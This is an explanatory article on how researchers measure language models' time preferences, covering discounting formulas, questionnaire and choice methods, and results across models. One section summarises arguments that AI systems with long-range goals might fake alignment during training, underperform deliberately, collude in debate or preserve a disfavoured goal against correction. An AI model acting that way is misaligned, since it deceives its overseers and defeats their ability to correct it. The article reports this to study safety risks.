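# Time preferences of language models: what they say, what they choose and how they act

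## Time preference and the ways to observe it

Time preference is the degree to which an outcome's value to a chooser depends on when it arrives. It shows up in intertemporal choices, which are choices between outcomes that arrive at different times. Economists and psychologists have long studied these choices in people and animals. More recently, researchers have given similar choices to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly because people now ask these programs for advice about savings and health, and partly because an AI system that plans far ahead raises safety problems that a short-sighted one does not.

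*It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) gives the example of a dieter who orders a salad, then orders dessert when handed the dessert menu. The dessert is a small pleasure now, while better health is a larger benefit later. Experimenters usually pose this kind of choice with money, for example between $15 today (the smaller-sooner reward) and $35 in 13 days (the larger-later reward).

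### Two formulas for discounting

A discount rate is a number for how fast a reward loses value with delay. The simplest way to use one comes from banking and goes by the name of exponential discounting:

value = reward × γ^t

Here t is the delay and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of value that survives each unit of time. In Newall and Peacey's example, interest is 10% a year, compounded continuously, so γ is about 0.905 per year and $1 due in ten years is worth about $0.37 today. The economist Paul Samuelson applied the formula to satisfaction instead of money and replaced the interest rate with a personal rate of impatience. There is no correct value of γ, and a low one means only that the person wants things soon.

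Psychologists more often use the hyperbolic form:

value = reward / (1 + kt)

A larger k means steeper discounting. Its value can only be interpreted with its unit of time, because a k of 0.01 per day means much steeper discounting than a k of 0.01 per year. At k = 0.0016 per day, $100 due in 365 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.0016 × 365), or about $63 today. At k = 0.013 per day, it is worth about $17. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, which is 625 days for the first k and about 77 days for the second.

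Both values of k come from measurements. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard 27-item questionnaire to several models. They estimated a k of 0.0016 per day for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the same value for a Gemini and a Claude model. The human figure of 0.013 comes from the control group in an older study of heroin patients. The models look far more patient than people on these figures, but the same team got much higher values of k from Qwen3-8B when they varied the delayed sum to find where each answer changed. The 0.0016 is therefore best read as a score on this particular questionnaire.

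### How a preference can reverse

The choice of formula matters most when time passes. Suppose a chooser with a hyperbolic k of 0.013 per day can have $60 on some date or $100 ninety days later. The table gives the present value of each sum as the first date approaches.

| Days until the $60 | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | $10.44 | $14.46 | $100 |
| 100 | $26.09 | $28.82 | $100 |
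| 30 | $43.17 | $39.06 | $60 |
| 0 | $60.00 | $46.08 | $60 |

A year ahead, the chooser plans to wait for the $100. From about 58 days before the $60 is due, the chooser values the $60 more and wants that instead. This is a preference reversal like the dieter's, because the chooser's preference changes while the sums and the gap between them stay the same.

Exponential discounting cannot produce a preference reversal. Moving both dates a year further off multiplies both values by the same factor, γ^365 if γ is per day, so whichever reward was worth more still is. Even a very impatient exponential discounter will therefore keep the same preference as the dates approach. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that an exponential formula can and does allow reversals if the smaller reward has a steeper discount rate than the larger one, but this requires two free parameters,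 while the hyperbola needs only one.

Hyperbolic discounting does not guarantee a reversal either. At k = 0.0016 per day, the $100 is worth about $87 even when the $60 is available immediately, so a chooser with that k waits for the $100 no matter how far away the two dates are. A researcher can test a language model for a reversal without waiting a year, by asking about the same pair twice and adding 365 days to both dates the second time.

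### A discount rate is not a time horizon

A time horizon is the furthest future moment whose outcomes count in a decision. Someone who does not discount but has a horizon of 30 days would value $100 due in 29 days at the full $100, and $100 due in 31 days at nothing. Someone with k = 0.013 per day and no horizon would value those two payments at about $73 and $71, and would still value $100 due in ten years at about $2.

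How steeply someone discounts is different from how far ahead they look, because a person can be patient up to a deadline and indifferent to rewards after it. The two are easy to confuse because a steep discounter often behaves as if the horizon were close. If a later reward of $100 is worth only $2 to them now, it will rarely change their decision. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* even describes the steepness of discounting as specifying how far ahead delayed rewards should count. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it fails for the person with a deadline.

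Newall and Peacey build a theory on the difference between a person's discount rate and their horizon, which is how far ahead they think. In their model, people discount at a constant rate, as in Samuelson's formula, but count only the consequences they have mentally simulated. On this account, a dieter gives in to temptation because the health benefits lie further ahead than he has pictured, and thinking further ahead would help him. The theory has not yet been tested directly, but Newall and Peacey cite an experiment that measured horizons separately. Researchers asked people to continue a story about a man who wakes up and begins to think about his future. Heroin addicts' continuations reached nine days ahead on average, against 4.7 years for a matched comparison group. The task didn't measure discount rates because participants made no choices between rewards.

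A time horizon can also come from the situation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that a deadline limits which plans make sense. If an investor needs her money within two years, an investment that pays out after ten years is useless to her, however patient she is.

### How language models learn, and two kinds of myopia

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give the actual next token a higher probability. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage, including one in which someone considers a pension plan.

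Post-training is all the training after that. Developers train the model on sample conversations so that it follows instructions, and adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

Pre-training scores each predicted token, while reinforcement learning can score a whole episode, meaning one complete conversation or task. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward an early sacrifice that leads to a gain later in the same episode. This gives "myopia" two meanings. A system is per-step myopic if it optimises only its current output or action and never makes a sacrifice now for a gain at a later step. It is per-episode myopic if it considers everything within the current task or training episode and nothing beyond it.

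*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to have long-range goals, gives the example of an AI that training rewards at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. A per-step myopic version would take whatever stamp its next action could secure. A per-episode myopic version might spend all morning arranging a trade that brings in a hundred stamps by evening, but would do nothing to get a stamp that would arrive the next day. The essay also considers a language model whose performance on one document determines which documents it sees next. If the model did badly on purpose at the start to get easier documents later, it would no longer be myopic.

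Both kinds of myopia differ from a high discount rate. The per-episode collector may weigh every hour of the day equally (γ = 1) and ignore everything after midnight. A myopic model can also give a patient answer to a question about money. Even a per-step myopic system could write "I would wait for the $100", because it gives up nothing at any later step by writing it. Whether next-word predictors are myopic in this per-step sense is disputed.

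### Why the horizon matters for AI safety

When developers retrain a system to remove behaviour they dislike, the system has a stake in the result only if its goals extend beyond the current episode. If it has goals for next year, the retraining may change what it will pursue then, and its behaviour now affects how the retraining goes. It therefore has a reason to plan across tasks.

*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways long-range goals could affect an AI system's behaviour. A system might behave as its developers wish during training so that training changes it as little as possible, which researchers call deceptive alignment. It might also avoid trying out behaviours that training would then reinforce. Some safety proposals have two AI systems debate to expose each other's errors, but systems with long-range goals could do better over repeated rounds by colluding. The essay also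 gives the example of an AI that has come to value only blue stamps, although training rewards every colour. If it cares only about today, it collects blue stamps, scores badly, and training corrects it. If it cares about the indefinite future, it may collect all colours for now to keep its preference for blue intact.

The essay argues that models could develop long-term goals even though training gives no reward for anything after the episode, which would seem to make myopia the default. One reason is that an open-ended goal is simpler than a goal with a closing time, and training may favour simple goals. Another is that developers can reward long-range thinking by accident, as when a human judge scores a new software feature by guessing how many users it will eventually bring in. These arguments are about what could happen, and the experimental support was thin. Readers discussing the essay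 could point to little beyond small demonstrations, most of which relied on an extra outer loop that selects among several trained models.

A short time horizon also carries risks. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) worry about assistants that nudge their users towards myopic choices. It therefore matters whether anyone can measure a model's horizon.

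### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct method is to ask a model how patient it is or how far ahead it cares. Its answer is its stated horizon. A researcher can also describe two rewards and have the model pick one. This is a hypothetical choice, because the model receives neither reward. The questionnaire scores for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude are based on such choices. An enacted choice is an action in a task that changes what the model faces next. For example, if a model playing a game invests this turn's points instead of banking them, it starts the next turn with fewer.

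The literature uses the terms "stated preferences" and "revealed preferences" inconsistently. Economists distinguish them by whether the stakes are imaginary or real. Hanley and Czajkowski, writing about environmental economics, count choices in hypothetical settings as stated preferences and use "revealed" only for observations of actual behaviour. *Real choices and hypothetical choices* (Harrison, 2024) makes the same distinction. By that standard, an unpaid questionnaire about money collects stated preferences.

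Several language-model papers distinguish stated from revealed preferences differently. Mazyaki and colleagues call a model's answers to unpaid time trade-offs its "revealed time preference". Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, ask a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five and call the answer a stated preference. They then describe a car about to hit five pedestrians, ask whether it should swerve into someone else, and call that answer a revealed preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the terms the same way for moral dilemmas across 24 models.

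Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice about an imaginary car has no consequences. In their own experiments, a model chooses between two tasks, such as alphabetising a shorter or a longer list, and then has to do the one it chose. They are right about what economists mean by "revealed preference", but the term now covers so many procedures that it is safest to use it for any preference inferred from choices, and to state each time whether the choices were hypothetical or enacted.

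The kinds of evidence need to be kept separate because there are reasons to doubt that they agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-ratings on various traits with their behaviour in described situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings went with lower scores for behaviour. Those traits did not concern time, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's stated time horizon matches its behaviour.

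Hypothetical choices have a weakness too, because the usual format forces the model to pick an option. When Mahajan and colleagues asked models which of two values mattered more and also allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", the models chose one of those two answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A model forced to choose between $60 sooner and $100 later will likewise give an answer whether or not it has a preference. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2020) explains that even people's choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than time preference. A person who can earn interest at a bank, for example, may just be comparing rates of return.

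Experiments on people suggest that the missing payment may matter less than the missing wait. The review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that people discount real and hypothetical money in much the same way, although one study found that smokers discounted real cigarettes more steeply than imaginary ones. In *Experience Matters* (Steele, Gwinner and colleagues, 2019), people chose between a few sweets after a short delay and more sweets after a longer one, with delays of 5 to 30 seconds. They chose the larger, later reward more often when they only imagined the wait than when they had to sit through it. Whether the sweets were real made no difference to their choices.

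The closest a language model comes to a delay is a series of steps in a task, where taking a larger reward later means giving up a smaller one now. Only enacted choices require the model to make this tradeoff, because answering a questionnaire involves no waiting.

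## How a discount rate is estimated from a model's answers

To estimate a model's discount rate, researchers give it many hypothetical choices between a sooner and a later sum of money, then infer the rate that would produce its answers. They vary the sums until they find the indifference point, where the model chooses each option equally often. They repeat this at other delays and fit a curve to the indifference points. The methods differ mainly in which sum they vary and how they handle inconsistent answers.

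### Writing the question and forcing an answer

The wording of the question determines whose money is at stake. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered the money to the model itself, for example $1,000 in a month or $920 now. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had the model choose on behalf of a user. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) wrote as a user who has an offer and wants to know what to choose. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the model play a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances.

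A model could reasonably answer differently when it advises someone than when it plays a character. An adviser might compare the offer with what a savings account pays, while a character who is short of cash has a reason to take the money now. Ross and colleagues found a similar difference with gambles. GPT-4's choices shifted differently when it played a teenager or a senior citizen than when it advised one. That comparison concerned risk, so it only suggests that the same might happen with delays.

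Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes refused to choose, replying that an AI has no preferences. They got round this by adding a made-up reply to the conversation history in which the model agreed to take part in the survey. Their results therefore describe how the models choose after this apparent agreement. Mráz and Shenk accepted "it depends" as an answer and counted it as half a vote for each option, but it made up only 0.15% of responses.

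A model with no preference between two options may always pick the one labelled A when forced to choose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that this is how models express indifference. Most experimenters present each pair in both orders and average the results, so a model that always answers A is recorded as choosing each option 50% of the time.

The estimated rate can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked their questions once for a one-word answer and once for a short passage of reasoning followed by the answer. In Goli and Singh's study, reasoning first raised GPT-4's share of "later" choices from 16% to 34.5%, so rates from the two formats shouldn't be compared with each other.

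### Repeating the question or reading the probabilities

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's next-token probabilities. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable token, so repeating a question normally gives the same answer. At temperature 1 it picks at random according to the model's probabilities, so if "now" has a probability of 0.7, about 70 of 100 repetitions will answer "now".

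Ross and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used temperature 0, which takes less compute but makes a model that prefers an option 51% of the time look the same as one that always prefers it. The setting seems to matter somewhat. Ross and colleagues saw no significant shift when they lowered it to 0, but Mráz and Shenk found that Qwen3-32B required a later sum averaging 2.67 times the sooner one at temperature 0 and 3.22 times at 0.8. Randomness can also make replies unusable. When Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the temperature to 1 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, they could not use 9.8% of GPT-3.5's replies and analysed only the rest.

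Researchers who can read the probabilities directly don't need to sample. For a set of choices that did not involve money, Mráz and Shenk calculated:

margin = average log-probability per token of the long-term answer − the same average for the short-term answer

Averaging per token keeps a longer answer from scoring lower just because of its length. The margin between answers shows preferences too weak to change the model's answer at temperature 0. It is not a discount rate, though, because it doesn't correspond to any sum of money or length of delay.

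### One item from Kirby's questionnaire

Kirby's Monetary Choice Questionnaire is the 27-item list behind the k of 0.0016 per day for Qwen3-8B. Each item offers a sum today against a larger sum after a stated number of days. One of them pairs $31 today with $85 in 7 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two are worth the same when 31 = 85 / (1 + 7k), which gives:

k = (85/31 − 1) / 7 ≈ 0.25 per day

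Someone who takes the $31 has a k above 0.25 per day, and someone who waits has a k below it, so a single item shows only which side of its threshold a chooser's k is on. The other items have different thresholds. A chooser who followed the formula exactly would take the sooner sum on every item whose threshold was below their k and wait on the rest.

A model's answers rarely all fit a single discount rate, so the scorer tries a set of candidate rates and keeps the one that matches the most answers. Each candidate is the geometric midpoint of two neighbouring thresholds (the square root of their product). For Qwen3-8B, the best candidate matched 25 of the 27 answers (93%). This method can produce only a couple of dozen different scores, so the identical 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model may just mean that all three fall between the same two thresholds.

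The questionnaire also can't distinguish between very high discount rates. Its thresholds go up to about 0.25, so a chooser who always takes the sooner sum gets the same score whether k is 0.3 or 3.

### Searching for the flip point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised this ceiling by varying the later sum until the model's answer changed. They used binary search, so each question halved the range of sums at which the answer could change.

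Suppose a model takes $31 today over $85 in 7 days but would wait for $620. The next offer is about halfway between, at $352. If the model waits for that too, its answer must change somewhere between $85 and $352, so the next offer is $218. Nine questions narrow the range to about a dollar. If the model takes the $31 over $169 but waits for $170, its discount rate k is (170/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.64 per day. The fixed list would have shown only that k was above 0.25.

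The search stopped at 20 times the sooner sum, or $620 for this item, which corresponds to a k of about 2.7 per day. If the model still took the $31, the team recorded no boundary for the item. The mean k therefore leaves out the most impatient answers. For example, when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, 17 of its 27 items had no boundary, so its mean k covers only the other ten.

Binary search also assumes that the model's answer flips only once as the delayed amount rises. A model that waited for $150, refused to wait for $200 and waited again for $300 would still get a single k, whose value would depend on which amounts the search tested.

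### Fitting a curve across delays

A flip point gives k at one delay. To see how value falls over time, researchers need indifference points at several delays.

Ross and colleagues used the immediate-equivalent method, which Rachlin and colleagues had used with people in 1991. The model chooses between $1,000 after a delay and a sum of money now. The delays range from one month to 50 years. At each delay, the experimenters vary the immediate sum between $1,000 and $0 to find the amount at which half the answers are "now". If that amount is $400 at a delay of one year, then 400 = 1,000 / (1 + k), so k is 1.5 per year, or about 0.004 per day. The experimenters then use regression to find the k that best fits the amounts at all the delays.

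The hyperbola's fit is worth checking because it varies between models. It accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's points but only 57% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, so a single k describes Gemini's answers poorly. The method also loses precision at long delays. At k = 1.5 per year, $1,000 is worth $26 at a delay of 25 years and $13 at 50 years, and only a list with very small immediate sums can distinguish the two.

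Mazeika and colleagues kept the immediate sum at $1,000 and varied the later one from $500 to $30,000, with delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic function (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the choices and used it to find M, the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model was indifferent between them. Money received after that delay keeps 1/M of its value. For example, if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, M is 2 and money a year away keeps half its value.

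The M values also show which discounting formula fits better:

- hyperbolic: M = 1 + kt, which grows by the same amount each year
- exponential: M = 1/γ^t, which grows by the same factor each year

If a hyperbolic chooser and an exponential chooser both have an M of 2 at 12 months, the hyperbolic one has an M of 3 at 24 months and the exponential one an M of 4, a difference that noisy answers could easily hide. At 60 months they have 6 and 32. Long delays are therefore best for telling the formulas apart, but 32 is already outside a grid that ends at 30. Mazeika and colleagues compared the two formulas by their average error, leaving out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

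Mráz and Shenk designed a measure for answers that don't switch cleanly. At each of 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, they tested later sums of 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100 times the sooner one. They asked each question at eight scales, from $30 to $800 now, in case the model reacted to particular dollar amounts. They then averaged the share of "now" answers across the multiples, giving each multiple a weight equal to the stretch of the logarithmic scale around it. If A is that average, their "area-equivalent indifference multiplier" works out on this grid as:

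m* = 100^A

A model that takes the money now at every multiple up to 1.5 and waits from 2 upwards gets an m* of 1.73, the geometric midpoint of 1.5 and 2. A model that switches between 10 and 100 gets about 32, because the grid has no multiples in between. A model that never waits gets 100, although its true m* could be far higher.

Averaging lets the measure handle messy answers, but it can also produce an ordinary value from answers that make no sense. For example, a model that waits at every multiple except 100, where it takes the smaller sum now, would have an m* of 3.2, which is an ordinary value. Mráz and Shenk also published the shares of "now" answers behind the averages, which are better evidence than m* of whether a model was trading money against time at all.

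### Allowing for noise

Goli and Singh did not look for an indifference point. They assumed that the model makes errors, and that it makes more of them when the options are close in value. The probability of taking the sooner reward is then:

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

S and L are the present values of the sooner and later rewards. Each is the reward divided by (1 + δ)^(d/12), where δ is the yearly discount rate and d is the delay in months. The noise parameter μ sets how often the model chooses the option with the lower present value.

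Suppose the discount rate δ is 1, or 100% a year, and the choice is between 1,000 units in one month and 1,500 in 13 months. The later reward is then worth three quarters as much as the sooner one. The model takes the sooner reward 95% of the time if the noise parameter μ is 0.1, but only 57% of the time if μ is 1. The share of "sooner" answers to one question therefore isn't enough to estimate δ. Goli and Singh asked about many combinations of delay and interest and used maximum likelihood, which finds the δ and μ that make all the observed answers most probable.

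Fitting a formula uses every answer, including those far from the switching point, but the formula has to be right. Goli and Singh's formula assumes exponential discounting. The method also requires the model's choices to change with the interest on offer. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about equally often whether the interest was 5% or 200% a year, so Goli and Singh fitted no rate for it. GPT-4's choices did change, but some of its estimated rates were close to 200%, the highest interest on offer. Estimates that close to the limit depend heavily on the formula, because there are few choices beyond them to check against.

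They also paid the sooner reward after a month to avoid present bias, the extra weight people give to money they can have immediately. Kirby's questionnaire offers the sooner sum today, so its k includes any present bias, and the two kinds of rate are not comparable even after converting the units.

### Dividing a budget

In each of 25 tasks, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between a reward today and a reward in a month, rather than choose one or the other. The exchange rate between the two rewards changed across tasks. Before estimating anything, they tested whether any stable preference could explain all 25 allocations.

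The following pair of choices fails. The chooser has 100 points to spend in each task. In the first, a point buys $1 today or $2 in a month, and the chooser takes $80 today and $40 later. In the second, a point buys $2 today or $1 in a month, and the chooser takes $40 today and $80 later. In each task, the combination chosen in the other was available for only 80 points, so the chooser has preferred each combination to the other. This violates what economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference. They score consistency by the largest fraction of the budgets at which the contradiction disappears, which is 0.80 here and 1 for a perfectly consistent chooser.

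If the score is high enough, the researchers fit a utility function:

utility = α × u(today) + (1 − α) × u(in a month), where u(z) = z^ρ / ρ

An α (alpha) above 0.5 means extra weight on today, and (1 − α)/α is the share of its value that money keeps when it is delayed by a month. The other parameter, ρ (rho), describes how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls as the amount grows. Either-or questions don't separate the two effects. Someone who values $85 only slightly more than $31 will look impatient even if they don't mind waiting.

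With only one delay, the method can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. A high score on the consistency test also doesn't show that the chooser weighed the two dates, because putting 50 points on each date regardless of the exchange rate passes the test. It also gives an α of exactly 0.5, which would look like perfect patience.

### When there is no rate to estimate

GPT-3.5 had an average consistency score of 0.997 on the time tasks. The score fell to 0.884 when Chen and colleagues stated the exchange rates as points per unit of reward instead of units of reward per point, and to 0.908 when they replaced free allocation with a list of 11 options. They chose not to estimate preferences in either case because they could no longer tell whether the answers came from any well-behaved utility function, although the fitting program would still have produced an α.

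The scores in *EconEvals* show why such a number would be meaningless. Fish and colleagues offered $100 now against various sums in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half. They then compared the model's answers with those of a perfectly consistent chooser at every interest rate from 0% to 20% a year, in steps of 0.1%. At 5%, for example, such a chooser refuses $105 in a year and accepts $106. The rate with the smallest average gap, d, is the model's "litmus score", and its reliability is:

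reliability = 1 − d

A model that answers at random chooses "now" half the time at every sum, while the consistent chooser picks it always or never. The gap is 0.5 whatever the interest rate, so every rate fits equally badly and the choice of a "best" one is arbitrary. A model that always picks the first option gets the same result, because each question is also asked with the options reversed. Guessing therefore gives a reliability score of about 0.5, and the lowest score among the 16 models tested, 0.75, is only halfway from guessing to perfect consistency.

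Reliability alone isn't enough either, because a model that always picks the bigger number would match an interest rate of 0% perfectly and have a reliability of 1. To detect this, Fish and colleagues told the model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply, and offered sums just above and just below the threshold. The competency score is the share of correct answers. Always picking the bigger number would earn 0.5. The 15 models tested this way all scored at least 0.94.

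A model can also be competent without being reliable. In a separate *EconEvals* test of the trade-off between a company's revenue and equal pay for its workers, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 for competency and 0.65 for reliability. It could pursue either goal when told to, but it did not balance the two consistently.

Ross and colleagues had earlier used what they called a competence test. A model passed if it valued money less the later it came and if it preferred some money later to $0 now. Six of their nine models failed, four of them by taking the $0, and they estimated k only for the three that passed. Fish and colleagues consider this closer to a test of reliability, since it doesn't check whether a model can apply a rate it has been given.

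Even when a model scores well on both measures, the estimate still depends on the range of offers and the formula. The *EconEvals* scale ends at 20% a year, and the largest sum offered after a year was $120. Someone with the human k of 0.013 per day would want about $575 to wait that long, so they would take the $100 now every time and the test could not measure how impatient they were.

A single annual interest rate also can't accurately summarise a hyperbolic chooser's answers across several delays, because the rate falls as the delay grows. At k = 0.0016 per day, the continuously compounded rate implied by the chooser's indifference point is about 57% a year for a delay of one month and 27% a year for a delay of five years. The chooser could therefore look unreliable even if its answers were all consistent, and two studies with different delays could report very different rates for the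 same model.

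## What the choice studies found

Published discount rates range from about 200% a year to less than 4%. In 2023, GPT-3.5 usually took the sooner reward even when waiting paid 200% a year. In late 2025, GPT-5 mini chose $104 in a year over $100 now on a user's behalf. Language models seem to have gone from impatient to patient in about two years, though the tests and the people researchers compared them with also changed.

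### The early models (2023 and 2024)

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the studies from before 2025, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants who earn tokens. Each question offered 1,000 tokens in a month, or a larger number one month to three years later. GPT-3.5 picked the later reward 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%.

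GPT-3.5 ignored the interest rate, but its choices did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time. Goli and Singh describe this as a lexicographic preference, which means ranking options by date first and by amount only when the dates are equal. The description is only rough, because strictly following that rule would mean never picking the later reward, and GPT-3.5 picked it about one time in five.

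GPT-4 did respond to interest, but it tended to choose the later payment only when the interest was very high. Its estimated discount rates for tokens were roughly 170% to 220% a year. At 190%, $100 due in a year is worth about $34 today. Its rates for real currencies were lower, at 119% for US dollars and 129% for Danish kroner, but still far above those in the human studies that Goli and Singh cite, which were 4% to 30% for dollars and 25% to 28% for kroner.

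Ross and colleagues tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the immediate-equivalent method. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro all discounted more steeply than the people in Rachlin's 1991 experiment. This version of GPT-4 was therefore impatient in two quite different designs, so the tokens can't be the whole explanation. In both designs, however, the model had to answer before giving any reasons.

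Ross and colleagues give no discount rate for the six models that failed their competence test. Four of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models, took $0 now over money later. The other two, the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B, sometimes valued money more when it came later. It would be wrong to call these six models impatient, since their answers don't show a sensible tradeoff between money and time.

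### A patient result from GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-3.5 in the same year. The model had ignored interest rates of up to 200%, but in their study it looked slightly more patient than the average American. When it divided 100 points between today and a month from now, its estimated α (the weight on today) was 0.504, against 0.513 for people from a representative US sample who did the same tasks. On these figures, money delayed by a month keeps about 98% of its value for GPT-3.5 and 95% for people.

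This is less impressive given the other parameter, ρ, which was 0.466 for GPT-3.5 and 0.981 for people. Suppose a point buys twice as much in a month as it does today. A chooser with GPT-3.5's parameters puts about 64 of the 100 points on the later date, although moving the other 36 would double what they buy. A chooser with the human parameters puts nearly all the points on the later date.

A low ρ, which economists interpret as a wish for steady income, could also come from a habit of dividing things fairly evenly. Chen and colleagues suspect such a habit in the version of the task where they reworded the prices. They suggest that the model moves towards the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar because the phrase "50-50 split" is so common in text about allocations.

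GPT-3.5 looked impatient when it had to pick one reward but patient when it could divide the money. A person might also answer the two kinds of question differently, but the contrast shows that impatience in early models can't explain all the results from 2023.

### The language of the question

Goli and Singh tested prompts in 22 languages and found that the language greatly affected how often the models chose the later reward. GPT-4 chose it 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 37.2% and 6.6%.

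Goli and Singh wanted to know whether grammar explained the differences. A German speaker can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow" in the present tense, while English usually requires "will" or "going to". Linguists say that German has weak future-time reference and English has strong. Earlier research had found that people who speak languages with weak future-time reference save more and plan further ahead. One proposed reason is that their grammar makes the future feel less separate from the present.

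GPT-4 showed the same pattern. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for its yearly discount rate, where 1 means 100% a year.

| | 10 weak-future languages | 12 strong-future languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
| Reasoning first | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

The effect of grammar is small compared with the other differences in the study. When asked for only an answer, GPT-4 valued $100 due in a year at $34 to $37 in the first group of languages and $31 to $34 in the second. Asking it to reason first changed its discount rate by much more than the grammar did.

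The evidence is also limited because the thousands of answers amount to a comparison of 10 languages with 12, and several of the 10 are closely related, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, or Malay and Indonesian. Anything else these languages share, including how much text the model had learned from in each, could produce the same gap. The ranking of the languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 reasoned first. The results seem to show that translating a question can change the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that the future tense is the reason.

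### Recent models choosing for a user

In the litmus test, 16 models chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and their choices implied much lower rates. The table shows the continuously compounded yearly interest rate that best fits the choices of each of seven models.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
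| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

For a one-year wait, the best-fitting switching point is about $110 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $106 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more meaningful because its answers fit a single rate better, with a reliability of 0.94 compared with 0.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

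Newer models were not always more patient, though. Google's scores went from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In one of 20 runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, a return of almost 60% a year. It explained that the user might need the cash, that the payer might default, and that $5 was too little to justify tracking the payment for a month. A financially careful person might give the same reasons without caring less about the future.

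Fourteen of the 16 overall scores lie between 3.8% and 7.5%. This is roughly what a saver or a cautious investor might hope to earn, so the models may have been comparing the offer with other uses of the money. An adviser could sensibly recommend waiting only if it earns the user at least as much as a bank would pay. That advice would be the same for a patient user and for an impatient one who can borrow at a similar rate. A litmus score of 5% may therefore reflect a model's knowledge of interest rates more than its time preference.

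### Other signs of patience

Kirby's questionnaire also gave low discount rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B and 0.013 for humans.

The flip-point search gave the opposite ranking. The mean k was 0.076 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, and the medians were 0.018 and 0.057. All four are above the human figure of 0.013, although that figure comes from the ordinary questionnaire. The search found no flip point for 19 of Qwen3-8B's 27 items, so that model's mean and median cover only the remaining eight.

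A model can get a low questionnaire score without taking the delay into account. On Kirby's list, the extra money shrinks as the wait grows, from more than 170% for a wait of seven days to 7% or less for five or six months. A chooser who ignored the dates and waited whenever the later sum was at least 18% larger would give the same 27 answers as a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.0016 per day. Qwen3-8B's score alone can't rule out such a rule, though it doesn't show that the model used one.

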